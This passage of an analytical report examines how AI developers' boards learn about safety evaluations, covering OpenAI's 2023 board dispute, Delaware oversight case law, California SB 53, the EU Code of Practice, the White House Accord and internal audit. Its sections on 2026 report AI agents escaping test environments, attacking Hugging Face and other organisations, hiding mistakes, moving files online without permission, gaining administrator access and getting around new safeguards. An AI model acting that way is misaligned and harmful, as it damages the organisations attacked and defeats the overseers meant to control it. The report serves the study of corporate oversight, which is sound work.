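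The memo was also selective. Murati supplied most of the screenshots, and Sutskever, who had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, arranged them to "paint a picture". Relying on two executives' accounts was better than hearing only from Altman, and Murati later gave some of the same evidence under oath. But the directors would have learned more about the claims on safety approvals from the Deployment Safety Board's records than from the memo's 52 pages of screenshots. Sutskever seems to have drawn a similar lesson, testifying that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

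### What the replies answer

Altman has publicly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. He testified in court that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, according to Axios. That testimony gives jurors a reason to doubt Musk's motives but doesn't show how many GPT-4 enhancements the committee had approved. Toner said Altman had an innocuous-sounding explanation whenever directors raised a particular case. Some of those explanations may have been true, but she concluded from the number of cases that directors could no longer believe him.

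Bret Taylor, who became chair after Altman's return, replied to Toner's interview in 2024. He cited a review that a law firm, WilmerHale, had carried out with an independent committee of the new board. It concluded that the old board's decision was not based on concerns about any of the following:

- product safety or security
- the pace of development
- OpenAI's finances
- OpenAI's statements to investors, customers or business partners

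That list does not include what Altman told the directors, which Toner gave as the reason for firing him. According to Fortune, she testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". She also denied that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board. Her account is therefore compatible with Taylor's summary.

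The review's conclusion about why the directors acted doesn't show whether they had accurate safety information at the time. A director who catches a chief executive giving a wrong answer about a safety approval might dismiss him for being unreliable, without believing the product was dangerous. Taylor could then accurately say that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety, even though the wrong answer had been about safety.

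Outsiders can't check how closely WilmerHale examined the approvals. Toner and McCauley complained in *The Economist* that OpenAI had not given the report to employees, the press or the public. WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever. He testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Larry Summers, the directors whose committee oversaw the investigation, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

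Taylor also noted that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. This is strong evidence that staff wanted him back, but most would not have known what he had told directors privately. Toner thought some employees feared him and others believed the company would collapse without him.

The old board weakened its own case by giving so little detail. The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the board's public wording "just didn't sort of suffice" and that the directors could have told him about the incidents behind it. Nadella was not neutral, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. But Microsoft had also taken part in the Deployment Safety Board, so if the directors had asked him which GPT-4 enhancements the committee had approved, his staff could probably have told them that week.

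### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The reports from 2026 come from employees and a state government, not from directors. *The New York Times* reported, in an article that DT Next republished, that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that staff were not properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

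The *Times* saw the messages, so this is better documented than most of the claims about 2022. Its two sources also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, including questions about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said executives dismissed the questions or acted too slowly.

Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesperson, replied that the company took all security reports and concerns seriously and had internal channels for safety issues. He also said OpenAI had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. The *Times* disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

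In the article, neither the employees nor Pusateri says whether the warnings reached directors. The executives who received the warnings may have told the Safety and Security Committee, or the employees may have reached directors through another channel.

Altman may not have known about the warnings. Employees told the *Times* that he was not closely involved in security, and that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions. If Altman briefed the board, he could have reported everything he knew and still left out the two emails. In that case, the warnings would not have reached the chief executive, whereas Toner's complaint about 2022 was that the chief executive himself was the obstacle.

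According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Executives could not have told directors about OpenAI's role before then, but they had known for months about warnings from two employees who considered the monitoring inadequate.

Suppose that directors got an otherwise full report on the attack on 20 July that did not mention the emails. They would have learned that monitoring had failed, but not that staff had predicted the problem and executives had chosen to keep to the schedule. Directors need to know about the prediction and the executives' choice to judge whether better software will fix the problem or whether the company needs a different way of deciding when to stop a test.

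Executives can argue that large companies receive many warnings, and that the correct ones look obvious only afterwards. A board that received every email raising a concern would soon stop reading them. Overruling the two employees would be reasonable if someone had examined the monitoring and found it adequate. The reply the *Times* describes is harder to defend, because it concerned the release date and did not answer their objection.

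Directors could ask for a short list of safety objections that executives had overruled because of a deadline. The two emails would have taken up one line:

> Two staff members consider the monitoring of current tests inadequate. Management has decided to continue without changes in order to meet the release date.

### More than 80 losses of control

California's November complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state more than 80 losses of control, which raises the same question of whether directors were told. The California Attorney General makes the allegations "on information and belief", meaning the state believes them but has not yet had to prove them. OpenAI has objected that the suit singles it out, and no court has tested either side's account.

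It isn't clear which incidents the figure of "more than 80" includes. The *Times* describes about a dozen in which OpenAI's systems hacked organisations, tried to, or took other actions such as hiding mistakes and moving files onto the open internet without permission. A loss of control could also be an agent reaching a forbidden website and doing nothing there, or an attack inside the company. The state alleges that a swarm of agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. If one director read "about a dozen incidents" and another read "more than 80", both reports might be accurate but use different definitions.

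The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape before the Hugging Face attack, but in the complaint's introduction it doesn't specify which signs staff ignored and which they missed. The distinction matters because staff could have reported only the signs they noticed, and executives could not have passed the others on to the board.

The *Times* reports that after an agent got around new safeguards in September, OpenAI looked back through its records and found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time.

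Dates would show whether monitoring or management caused a delay. In a hypothetical case, an incident occurs on 3 March, a review uncovers it on 25 September, and executives report it to the committee on 1 October. Directors learn of it after 212 days, of which poor monitoring accounts for 206 and management for six. If executives had found out on 4 March and still waited until 1 October, the total delay would have been the same, but management would have caused all but one day of it.

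To tell where the delays occurred, outsiders would need four dates for each of the 80 incidents: when it happened, when staff noticed it, when an executive learned of it and when directors did. If OpenAI has withheld as much information as the state says, even investigators with subpoenas may not be able to tell.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

The *Times* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic, like OpenAI, revealed that their most advanced AI had escaped from test environments and attacked other computer infrastructure in 2026 without the companies' knowledge. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three of Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

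The companies did not know about the attacks as they happened, so their directors could not have known either. It is not known when executives at each company found out, or whether they told directors before the public. Anthropic's directors, for example, might have received a report weeks before the July announcement or on the same day.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who often criticises the company, told the *Times* that the incidents were in some sense specific to OpenAI because of its poor security and sloppy training, but that other developers were not much better. His comparison was about security and doesn't show which company's executives briefed their directors more honestly.

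Almost all the detailed cases come from OpenAI, but this is weak evidence that its executives withhold more than those at other developers. The cases became public because OpenAI's directors found out about some of the problems, fired the chief executive, lost the struggle that followed and then talked. Several of those directors later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. If directors never discover an omission, they have nothing to dispute or testify about, so outsiders can't distinguish their company from one whose executives leave nothing out.

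### False statement, omission, late notice or unknown

The classifications below assume that the account of each case is accurate. "Late notice" means that directors got the information too late for it to affect the decision.

| Case | Classification | What would confirm or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of three GPT-4 enhancements | False statement to directors, and a lie only if Altman knew that it was false | The Deployment Safety Board's dated approvals and the minutes of the directors' meeting |
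| GPT-4 test in India | Omission, if Altman knew about the test | The date when OpenAI's executives learned of it |
| ChatGPT's launch | Late notice, from social media | Any board paper or email that mentioned the launch beforehand |
| Legal clearance to skip the safety board | False statement to an executive. What directors heard at the time is unknown | Kwon's own account and the committee's record for GPT-4 Turbo |
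| Employees' warnings about monitoring in 2026 | Unknown | The committee's papers from the months before July |
| The Hugging Face attack | Unknown, though executives could not have reported OpenAI's role before they discovered it | The date and content of the first briefing to directors |
| More than 80 losses of control | Unknown, and probably a mixture | The four dates for each incident |
| Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta | Unknown | The date when each company's executives found out and the date when they told directors |

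## What law and voluntary agreements require directors to be told

Most of the disputed events at OpenAI happened in 2022 and 2023, when no statute required an AI developer's executives to tell directors about any particular safety test. Directors had a general duty to oversee the company, and executives had a general duty to be honest with them. Newer rules and agreements on AI mention directors, but few address what a report to the board contains.

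Directors' general duties depend on where their company is incorporated. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State and SpaceX is incorporated in Texas. Courts in those states may rule differently.

### How Delaware's oversight duty developed

Caremark was a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after federal investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients. Stockholders sued its directors for failing to prevent the misconduct. In *In re Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that their company has a reporting system that gives them timely information, including about whether the company is obeying the law. Allen thought the claims against Caremark's directors were weak and described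 this kind of claim as possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough, and most large Delaware companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for it.

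A weak reporting system can satisfy this test. If the invented company's chief executive sent directors half a page on safety every quarter, a court would probably accept that the directors had tried to stay informed and had not breached their duty, even if the half page left out the server evaluation every time.

### Ice cream, a cancer drug and the 737 MAX

The Delaware Supreme Court required more of directors in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people. According to the plaintiff, managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The board's minutes showed that management had given directors some favourable information on the subject, but did not mention the reports that gave a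 much worse picture.

A lower court had dismissed the case, partly because Blue Bell had safety manuals and inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court reinstated it because those arrangements informed managers, and the directors' duty requires an effort to inform the board. It reasoned that food safety was so central to an ice cream company that directors had to try to monitor it themselves. Safety evaluations are arguably just as central to a company whose main product is a frontier model, though no Delaware court seems to have ruled on that.

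In *In re Clovis Oncology* (2019), the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main court for company disputes, allowed a claim against the company's directors to proceed because they had allegedly ignored a warning from their own reporting system. Clovis was testing a lung cancer drug, and the trial's rules counted a patient's response only if a later scan confirmed it. Executives publicly reported a higher response rate that included unconfirmed cases. The plaintiffs alleged that the directors had seen information showing this and let the executives continue.

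The disagreement over confirmed responses resembles the choice between 24 and 31 failures in the invented server evaluation. Letting management publish the lower count would put directors in a difficult position if they had seen both counts and knew that the company's rules required the higher one, but not if they had seen only "99.7%".

The Boeing case combined missing reports with a warning that nobody could overlook. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In *In re Boeing* (2021), the Court of Chancery found that stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach:

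- **No reporting system for safety.** No board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety, directors did not discuss it regularly, and employees had no channel for bringing safety complaints to the board. Management reported on safety when it chose to. The judge described some of those reports as one-sided at best and false at worst.
- **An ignored warning.** After the first crash, the directors allegedly treated it mainly as a problem of public relations and legal exposure, and accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe.

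Boeing had plenty of engineers, safety procedures and reports to managers. As in the Blue Bell case, the court distinguished these from a system that served the board. It also did not count occasional updates at management's discretion as such a system. This part of the ruling bears most directly on management filtering, because it gives directors a legal reason to set a schedule and a list of subjects for management's reports in advance.

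None of these rulings found a director liable. The judges were deciding whether to dismiss the cases before trial, so they had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. Blue Bell's case later settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, so a case that survives a motion to dismiss can be expensive for the defense even without a verdict. Insurers paid the Boeing settlement.

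In both the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, stockholders used their right to inspect company records before suing, and the courts were willing to infer from missing entries in the minutes that a discussion had not taken place. This should make directors want their questions about safety recorded. But a careful secretary can write "the board discussed safety testing" for the same reason, and that entry would help the directors in court without showing what they had heard.

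### Where the duty stops

Plaintiffs usually lose these cases. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), stockholders sued directors of the software company SolarWinds after hackers used its software to reach thousands of customers. The full board had allegedly received no cybersecurity report for about two years. The Court of Chancery called this subpar but dismissed the case because the complaint did not show bad faith. The court also noted that the plaintiffs had not alleged that the company broke any cybersecurity law.

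Delaware judges have been far more willing to enforce directors' duty of oversight for legal compliance than for business risk. Until recently, this probably weakened any claim about AI safety evaluations, since few laws covered them. California law now requires some developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a claim could allege that directors failed to oversee compliance. AI statutes may therefore strengthen the duty even where they do not mention boards.

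The duty can also give directors a perverse incentive. A board with no reporting system risks a claim like the one against Blue Bell's directors, and a board that receives bad news and does nothing risks a claim like the one against Clovis's. Directors are legally safest with a respectable system that never delivers a warning, and management filtering can give them one. Most directors presumably want to know about serious dangers for other reasons, but the law of oversight gives them only a weak incentive to ask for raw evaluation data.

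In a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also have a duty to watch for serious problems in their own areas and to deal with them or report them upward. The judge rejected an early challenge to the claim against a former head of human resources, then dismissed the lawsuit on other grounds. Such a claim again requires bad faith, so it would be hard to win against an officer who honestly considered the logging failures minor, even if that judgement was poor.

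Delaware's Supreme Court has come closer to defining what an executive must disclose. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), a chief executive had negotiated a merger without telling his board that he had discussed a large pay proposal with an investor on the other side. The court treated information as material if it was relevant and important enough to matter to the directors' decision, and reversed the dismissal of the case. A 12% failure rate would probably be material to a vote on a release. But the chief executive in *Haley* hid a personal interest, and a court might be more reluctant to fault an executive who left out a test result to keep a report short.

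### Relying on officers' reports

Section 141(e) of the Delaware General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees, board committees and carefully chosen experts. Directors who rely on an outside expert must also reasonably believe that the subject is within that expert's competence.

Part-time directors could hardly function without this rule. It also means they can usually rely on "Safety testing complete: 99.7% compliance, approved for release" without asking for the longer paragraph, unless they have reason to doubt it.

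Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports, but a briefing does not always count as one. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors had approved the sale of their company after a meeting of about two hours, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who had not studied the sale agreement. Delaware's Supreme Court held that the talk did not count as a report they could rely on, because the statute protects "good faith, not blind, reliance". A director who approves a model after a short spoken briefing could face a similar argument if the executive giving it had never read the evaluation report.

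The protection also weakens when directors stop believing the chief executive, as OpenAI's former directors said they had with Altman. Directors in that position can't comfortably keep relying on the chief executive's summaries and have a strong reason to look at the underlying records.

### A director's right to inspect records

Section 220(d) gives any director the right to examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their role as a director. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper. The court can set conditions on the inspection.

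Directors have a good argument for access to raw evaluation data, because transcripts and logs are company records and deciding whether to delay a dangerous model is plainly related to a director's job. Delaware judges have described a director's right to information as essentially unfettered, with exceptions such as when a director's interests openly conflict with the company's. But no reported decision appears to have ordered an AI developer to give a director its evaluation logs.

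In March 2025, Delaware amended its statute to narrow stockholders' inspection rights, defining "books and records" as a list of mostly formal documents, including minutes and materials given to the board. Applied literally to a director, that definition could exclude an evaluation transcript that never went into a board paper. But legislators were responding to complaints about stockholders' demands, and a director's access rests on the duty to oversee the company, so a court would probably hesitate to limit directors to what management had already shown them.

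Practical obstacles may matter more than the legal ones:

- The director has to know which test to ask about.
- Court proceedings take weeks or months, even on the fast schedule that Delaware uses for these disputes. A launch may be days away.
- The company can reasonably object to sending files about a network attack to a director's personal computer. A secure room at the company's office would meet that objection, and so would a lawyer or technical adviser who agrees to confidentiality.
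- Suing one's own company is a drastic step for someone who has to work with its executives afterwards.

Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Christiano are directors of the OpenAI Foundation but not of the Group. Any right they have as directors under section 220(d) would cover the Foundation's records, but the evaluation logs are presumably in the Group's systems. The committee's access to the logs therefore probably depends more on the Foundation's control of the Group and on agreements between the two than on section 220(d).

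The right is still useful as a threat. An executive who knows a director could win in court has less reason to refuse a polite request, provided it comes early enough.

### Public benefit corporations and nonprofits

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, companies that pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Delaware requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors can therefore delay a profitable launch on safety grounds without having to show that the delay will raise profits later.

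Delaware's public benefit corporation statute changes what directors may consider far more than what executives must tell them. It requires a report on the public benefit at least every two years, but the report goes to stockholders. The statute protects directors' decisions about how to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests if those decisions are informed and disinterested, which gives a board some reason to ask for evidence. Stockholders can sue over that balance only if they hold enough shares, generally at least 2%. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Members of the public who might be harmed by a badly tested model cannot sue under this provision.

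The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, so it has no stockholders to bring a case like Blue Bell's. Its directors still owe it duties of care and loyalty, but enforcement depends mostly on whether an attorney general chooses to act. An attorney general can demand documents that a stockholder would struggle to get, and can attach conditions to a reorganisation, as the attorneys general of Delaware and California did with OpenAI in 2025.

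### Reports under the newer AI rules

Many of the reports that the newer AI rules require from companies go to governments or the public. The table separates these from the reports that go to directors.

| Rule | Who reports what to whom | How often | From what date | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, staff channel | The developer shares staff disclosures and its responses with officers and directors | At least once a quarter | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
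| California's SB 53, internal use of models | The developer sends summaries of risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Those responsible for assurance report on risk management to the board or an equivalent body | No fixed interval | The legal duties behind it began on 2 August 2025 | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show compliance with binding law |
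| New York's RAISE Act | The developer publishes a safety framework and reports serious incidents to the state | Within 72 hours for incidents | 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| White House Accord | Control teams and auditors report to an independent board committee | No fixed interval | Signed on 29 September 2026 | No |

### California's staff channel

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its duties concerning directors on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report a breach of the law's safety provisions or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or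 seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The developer must share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but this duty does not apply to an officer or director whom an employee accuses of wrongdoing. Sutskever had to improvise such an exception for his 2023 memo about Altman. The wording in FindLaw's copy of the Labor Code, current to 1 January 2026, matches the signed bill.

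Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that they must share "summaries" of the disclosures and responses, but that word does not appear in the provision. The difference could decide whether the law prevents management filtering at all, because a summary would let someone in management shorten what the employee wrote before directors read it. The provision seems to require the disclosures themselves, since the legislature used "summary" elsewhere in the same law when it meant one, including for the reports to the Office of Emergency Services. A developer might still need to remove details that would identify an anonymous employee.

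The duty also excludes many useful warnings. It covers only disclosures made through the required process, so the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring in 2026 would probably not have triggered it. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents have a right to use that process. The evaluator who objected to clearing seven server runs could probably use it, but would need to believe in good faith that the dispute indicated a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

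Quarterly reports can also arrive too late. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release major models roughly every 110 days. If an employee raises a concern 30 days before a launch, and the company sends reports every 91 days on a schedule unrelated to launches, the chance that a report goes out between the concern and the launch is 30/91, or about one in three. The law sets only a minimum frequency, so a board could ask to see each disclosure immediately.

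At OpenAI, the duty has the same gap as the right to inspect records. The law refers to the directors of the developer, and the developer is most naturally understood to be the Group. Read literally, the law would let the company comply without sending the disclosures to Kolter or Christiano, though it can choose to include them.

Enforcement of the duty to share disclosures with directors is limited. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes certain false statements, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Those penalties are in the Business and Professions Code and do not cover the duty to share disclosures with directors, which is in the Labor Code. A successful plaintiff can recover legal fees for a breach of the Labor Code section, but an employee may never find out whether the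 board received the disclosure, because the monthly updates to the employee must cover the investigation and the company's response but need not mention the board.

### California's other provisions

SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance practices and how they review risk assessments before deployment. It does not require developers to hold a board vote or send the assessments to directors. A company can therefore send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from its internal use of its models without showing it to its directors. A director could avoid this by asking for a copy of whatever the company sends the state.

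The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Whether this ban covers a misleading board paper is untested. A prosecutor could perhaps argue that it does, because the ban is not expressly limited to public statements, but a court might decide that an executive writing to the company's own directors is not the company making a statement.

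In September 2026 California added two laws on auditors. Neither requires a developer to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). One, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits AI controls for compliance with state law to register from 2029, though Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward. An audit report must set out its scope, results, supporting documentation and remedies. Auditors cannot evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

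These rules affect who writes an audit report and what it contains, but they apply only if an audit takes place. If a board commissioned a covered audit, it would get a report, and if management reduced that report to a sentence, a fuller version would still be on file elsewhere.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. It does not appear to have an equivalent to SB 53's quarterly reports to directors.

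The three-day deadline for notifying a regulator could still change what boards hear. Executives will find it awkward to leave directors uninformed for a month when the directors may learn about the incident from the regulator. The law creates that pressure only for events serious enough to report, which would not include a 12% failure rate in a test.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for annual safety audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) singles out Illinois for this requirement in its account of recent state laws. An auditor can find problems that management would not volunteer, but an annual audit is best suited to practices that change slowly, such as access controls and how staff record tests. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days would launch about three between audits. Directors also gain little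 from an audit if management receives the report first and sends them only the conclusions.

### The European Code

The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to describing how a board gets its information. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show they meet their duties for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Those duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

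Signatories to the Code must decide who will oversee serious risks, manage them, support and monitor that work, and provide assurance, meaning evidence that the risk controls are adequate. A board committee or another suitable independent body should oversee the risks. Gomez and colleagues explain that the assurance results must go to the management body or an equivalent governance body, but that each company may choose whether its own staff or outsiders do the assurance work. The Code suggests a head of internal audit as one possibility for the assurance role.

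Someone whose job is to check the risk managers is better placed to reveal management filtering than the risk managers themselves. In the invented company, that person could notice that the board paper left out the condition the safety group had attached to its approval of the launch. The Code also expects signatories to give people with these responsibilities enough resources, including access to information. A board committee could cite that commitment when asking for transcripts, although the Code gives directors no explicit right to raw evaluation data.

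The assurance concerns whether a company's risk processes are adequate, so a favourable report could be correct without mentioning any particular test. It need not list dropped evaluations or dissenting views. The chapter does not specify how often the board must receive reports, although signatories must assess their safety frameworks at least once a year.

### The White House Accord

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Microsoft did not sign. Each of the six companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently, and an independent committee of its board.

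The committee is to "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the internal and external auditors and evaluators, according to the accord text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It must also make sure that the company fixes any problems. On its face, this wording would let directors hear from several groups without the chief executive summarising their reports first. OpenAI's 2024 arrangement, by contrast, relied on company leadership for briefings about each major release.

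But the Accord is voluntary and has no common testing method or government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The Accord does not define "independent", give directors access to raw evaluation data, or forbid executives to edit reports before directors see them. A team that operates safety controls is part of the company, and its head may report to an executive who wants to see every draft.

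The companies met administration officials on 3 December 2026 and agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They would "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. A company without an existing safety committee could therefore have its auditor in place a month before its committee first met, and management would presumably have chosen the auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees that could make or review the choice.

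Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act that includes many of the Accord's principles, according to Crowell & Moring. Until such a law passes, a company that ignores the Accord mainly risks embarrassment and awkward questions in later lawsuits. For example, a stockholder could argue that directors who publicly promised a committee and never convened it must have known they were neglecting oversight.

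### Which rules affect the author or the content

Delaware's oversight duty requires directors to try to have a reporting system but lets them decide who writes the reports. SB 53 requires staff disclosures to reach directors and, read literally, has employees write at least part of what directors receive. The EU Code and the White House Accord bring in writers other than the executives responsible for a launch, but neither prevents those executives from influencing the text. AB 1405 specifies some of what an audit report must contain but doesn't require an audit. RAISE affects directors mostly through the pressure of having to tell someone else.

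None of the provisions on reports to directors requires a board paper to include sample sizes, test settings, dropped tests or dissent. A board can create that requirement itself and, in California, make it enforceable. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, so directors could insist that the framework contain a sentence such as this:

> Before each major release, the board safety committee will receive a report that the evaluators have approved. It will include the results of every planned evaluation, including any that staff changed, dropped or did not finish.

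Management could later propose removing the sentence, but the law would require the company to publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company with billions in revenue. Executives would probably be deterred more because skipping the report would break a public promise, and because the attorney general could ask the committee whether it had received the report.

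## Internal audit, risk officers and staff channels that report to the board

A rule that evaluators must approve the board's safety report works only if somebody notices when they haven't. Directors can learn of a missing approval from internal auditors, a risk officer, private meetings with technical staff, or a confidential channel for concerns. These people usually work for the company, so management has some power over them. The table shows the usual or recommended design of each.

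| Safeguard | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the people | What they may inspect | How a finding reaches directors | Where management can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The board or its audit committee approves these decisions for the head of audit, who hires the team | In principle, everything an audit requires | The head of audit reports to the committee | Budgets, access to systems, and pressure to soften or delay a finding |
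| Risk officer | Usually the chief executive, sometimes with the board's approval | Most of what other executives see, including drafts | Regular reports to a board committee | Pay, reassignment, and other duties that conflict with the role |
| Private meetings | Managers | Only what staff see in their own work | In conversation | Choosing who attends, and how managers treat them afterwards |
| Confidential channel | Managers, for the staff who report. Lawyers or compliance staff often run the channel | The reporter knows their own work, and an investigator may see more | A report goes to a director, or into a periodic summary | Deciding which concerns are serious, and working out who raised them |

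### What internal auditors would check

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) is based on a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. Some staff build and sell the product, specialists monitor and challenge them, and auditors check both groups without taking part in the work. In the invented company, the evaluators who ran the server test are specialists. An auditor would ask whether their 12% result reached the board.

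Schuett expects internal auditors to find weak risk practices, give directors more accurate information and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warns that audits slow work down, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that audits help only if the auditors are skilled enough to spot a problem.

The December 2025 paper by Gomez and colleagues sets out what such a unit could examine at an AI developer. It distinguishes three levels of audit, which would look at different parts of the server evaluation:

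- **Model-level audits** check whether tests and safeguards reflect how the model really behaves. An auditor could reread the 31 flagged runs and question the decision to clear seven. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce experts, can hold up a launch and goes out of date fastest.
- **System-level audits** check the controls around the model, such as access limits, monitoring and incident response. An auditor could switch off the logging on a practice server and see whether anyone noticed. Ordinary IT auditors have many of the necessary skills, but they wouldn't learn how often the model does the same thing.
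- **Governance-level audits** check who decides and what information they have. An auditor could compare the safety group's record with the board paper and find that the condition and the two dissents had disappeared. This is the cheapest level, and its findings stay valid longest.

Management filters results mostly at the governance level, so the cheapest kind of audit could catch much of the filtering. But an auditor who only compared documents wouldn't notice if the 12% figure itself was wrong. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had written risk registers and incident policies but left known weaknesses unpatched before its 2017 data breach.

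They also compare three ways to staff the unit. Employees know the company and can work with sensitive material inside its own security systems, but outsiders may doubt that the company can assess itself impartially. Employees who transfer from a safety team may also audit controls they designed, unless the company requires a waiting period. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company, has to receive sensitive data and may hope to sell consulting work to the same executives.

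Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which an employee heads the unit and brings in outside specialists. The employee and the specialists need clearly divided responsibilities, or each may assume that the other has checked something. A permanent head of audit can also notice between audits when a planned test is missing from the list.

Timing is a harder problem. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, and even a rapid, limited-scope review takes six to eight weeks. If a developer releases a major model every 110 days, that review takes up 38% to 51% of the time between releases. An auditor who starts when the board paper arrives will therefore finish too late. Automated checks could help with simple questions, such as whether every entry in the test register has a result.

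Management can still refuse access to transcripts or logs on security grounds, sometimes with good reason. Under professional standards, auditors who can't see enough evidence should offer only limited assurance and explain why. That explanation would be useful to directors, provided the version they read includes it.

### Which developers have such a unit

No leading AI developer appears to have publicly described an internal audit unit that checks its safety evaluations and reports to directors. The research group SaferAI scored twelve published safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* and gave seven of them 0% for internal audit. The scores measure what companies promise in these documents, so a company could have auditors and still score zero.

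Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have internal auditors for their accounts and general controls, as large listed companies usually do. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) also places the company's work on advanced models under internal audit, but this doesn't show that the auditors read evaluation transcripts. Anthropic has published an internal stress-testing team's review of its pilot report on sabotage risk. The review provides a second opinion, but there is no public sign that the team reports to the board.

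The situation may change soon, because the companies that signed the White House Accord are due to have internal teams checking their controls by the end of 2026. If those teams check only whether a procedure exists, directors will learn little about individual test results.

### Risk officers who answer to directors

A risk officer can be present when executives make a decision, while auditors usually review it afterward. American rules require large banks to have a chief risk officer who reports directly to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, goes further in its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). It recommends that the board or its risk committee approve the officer's appointment and dismissal, and that the bank disclose a dismissal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

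AI developers promise much less. In SaferAI's assessment, the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% and was the only company to document a similar position in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25%.

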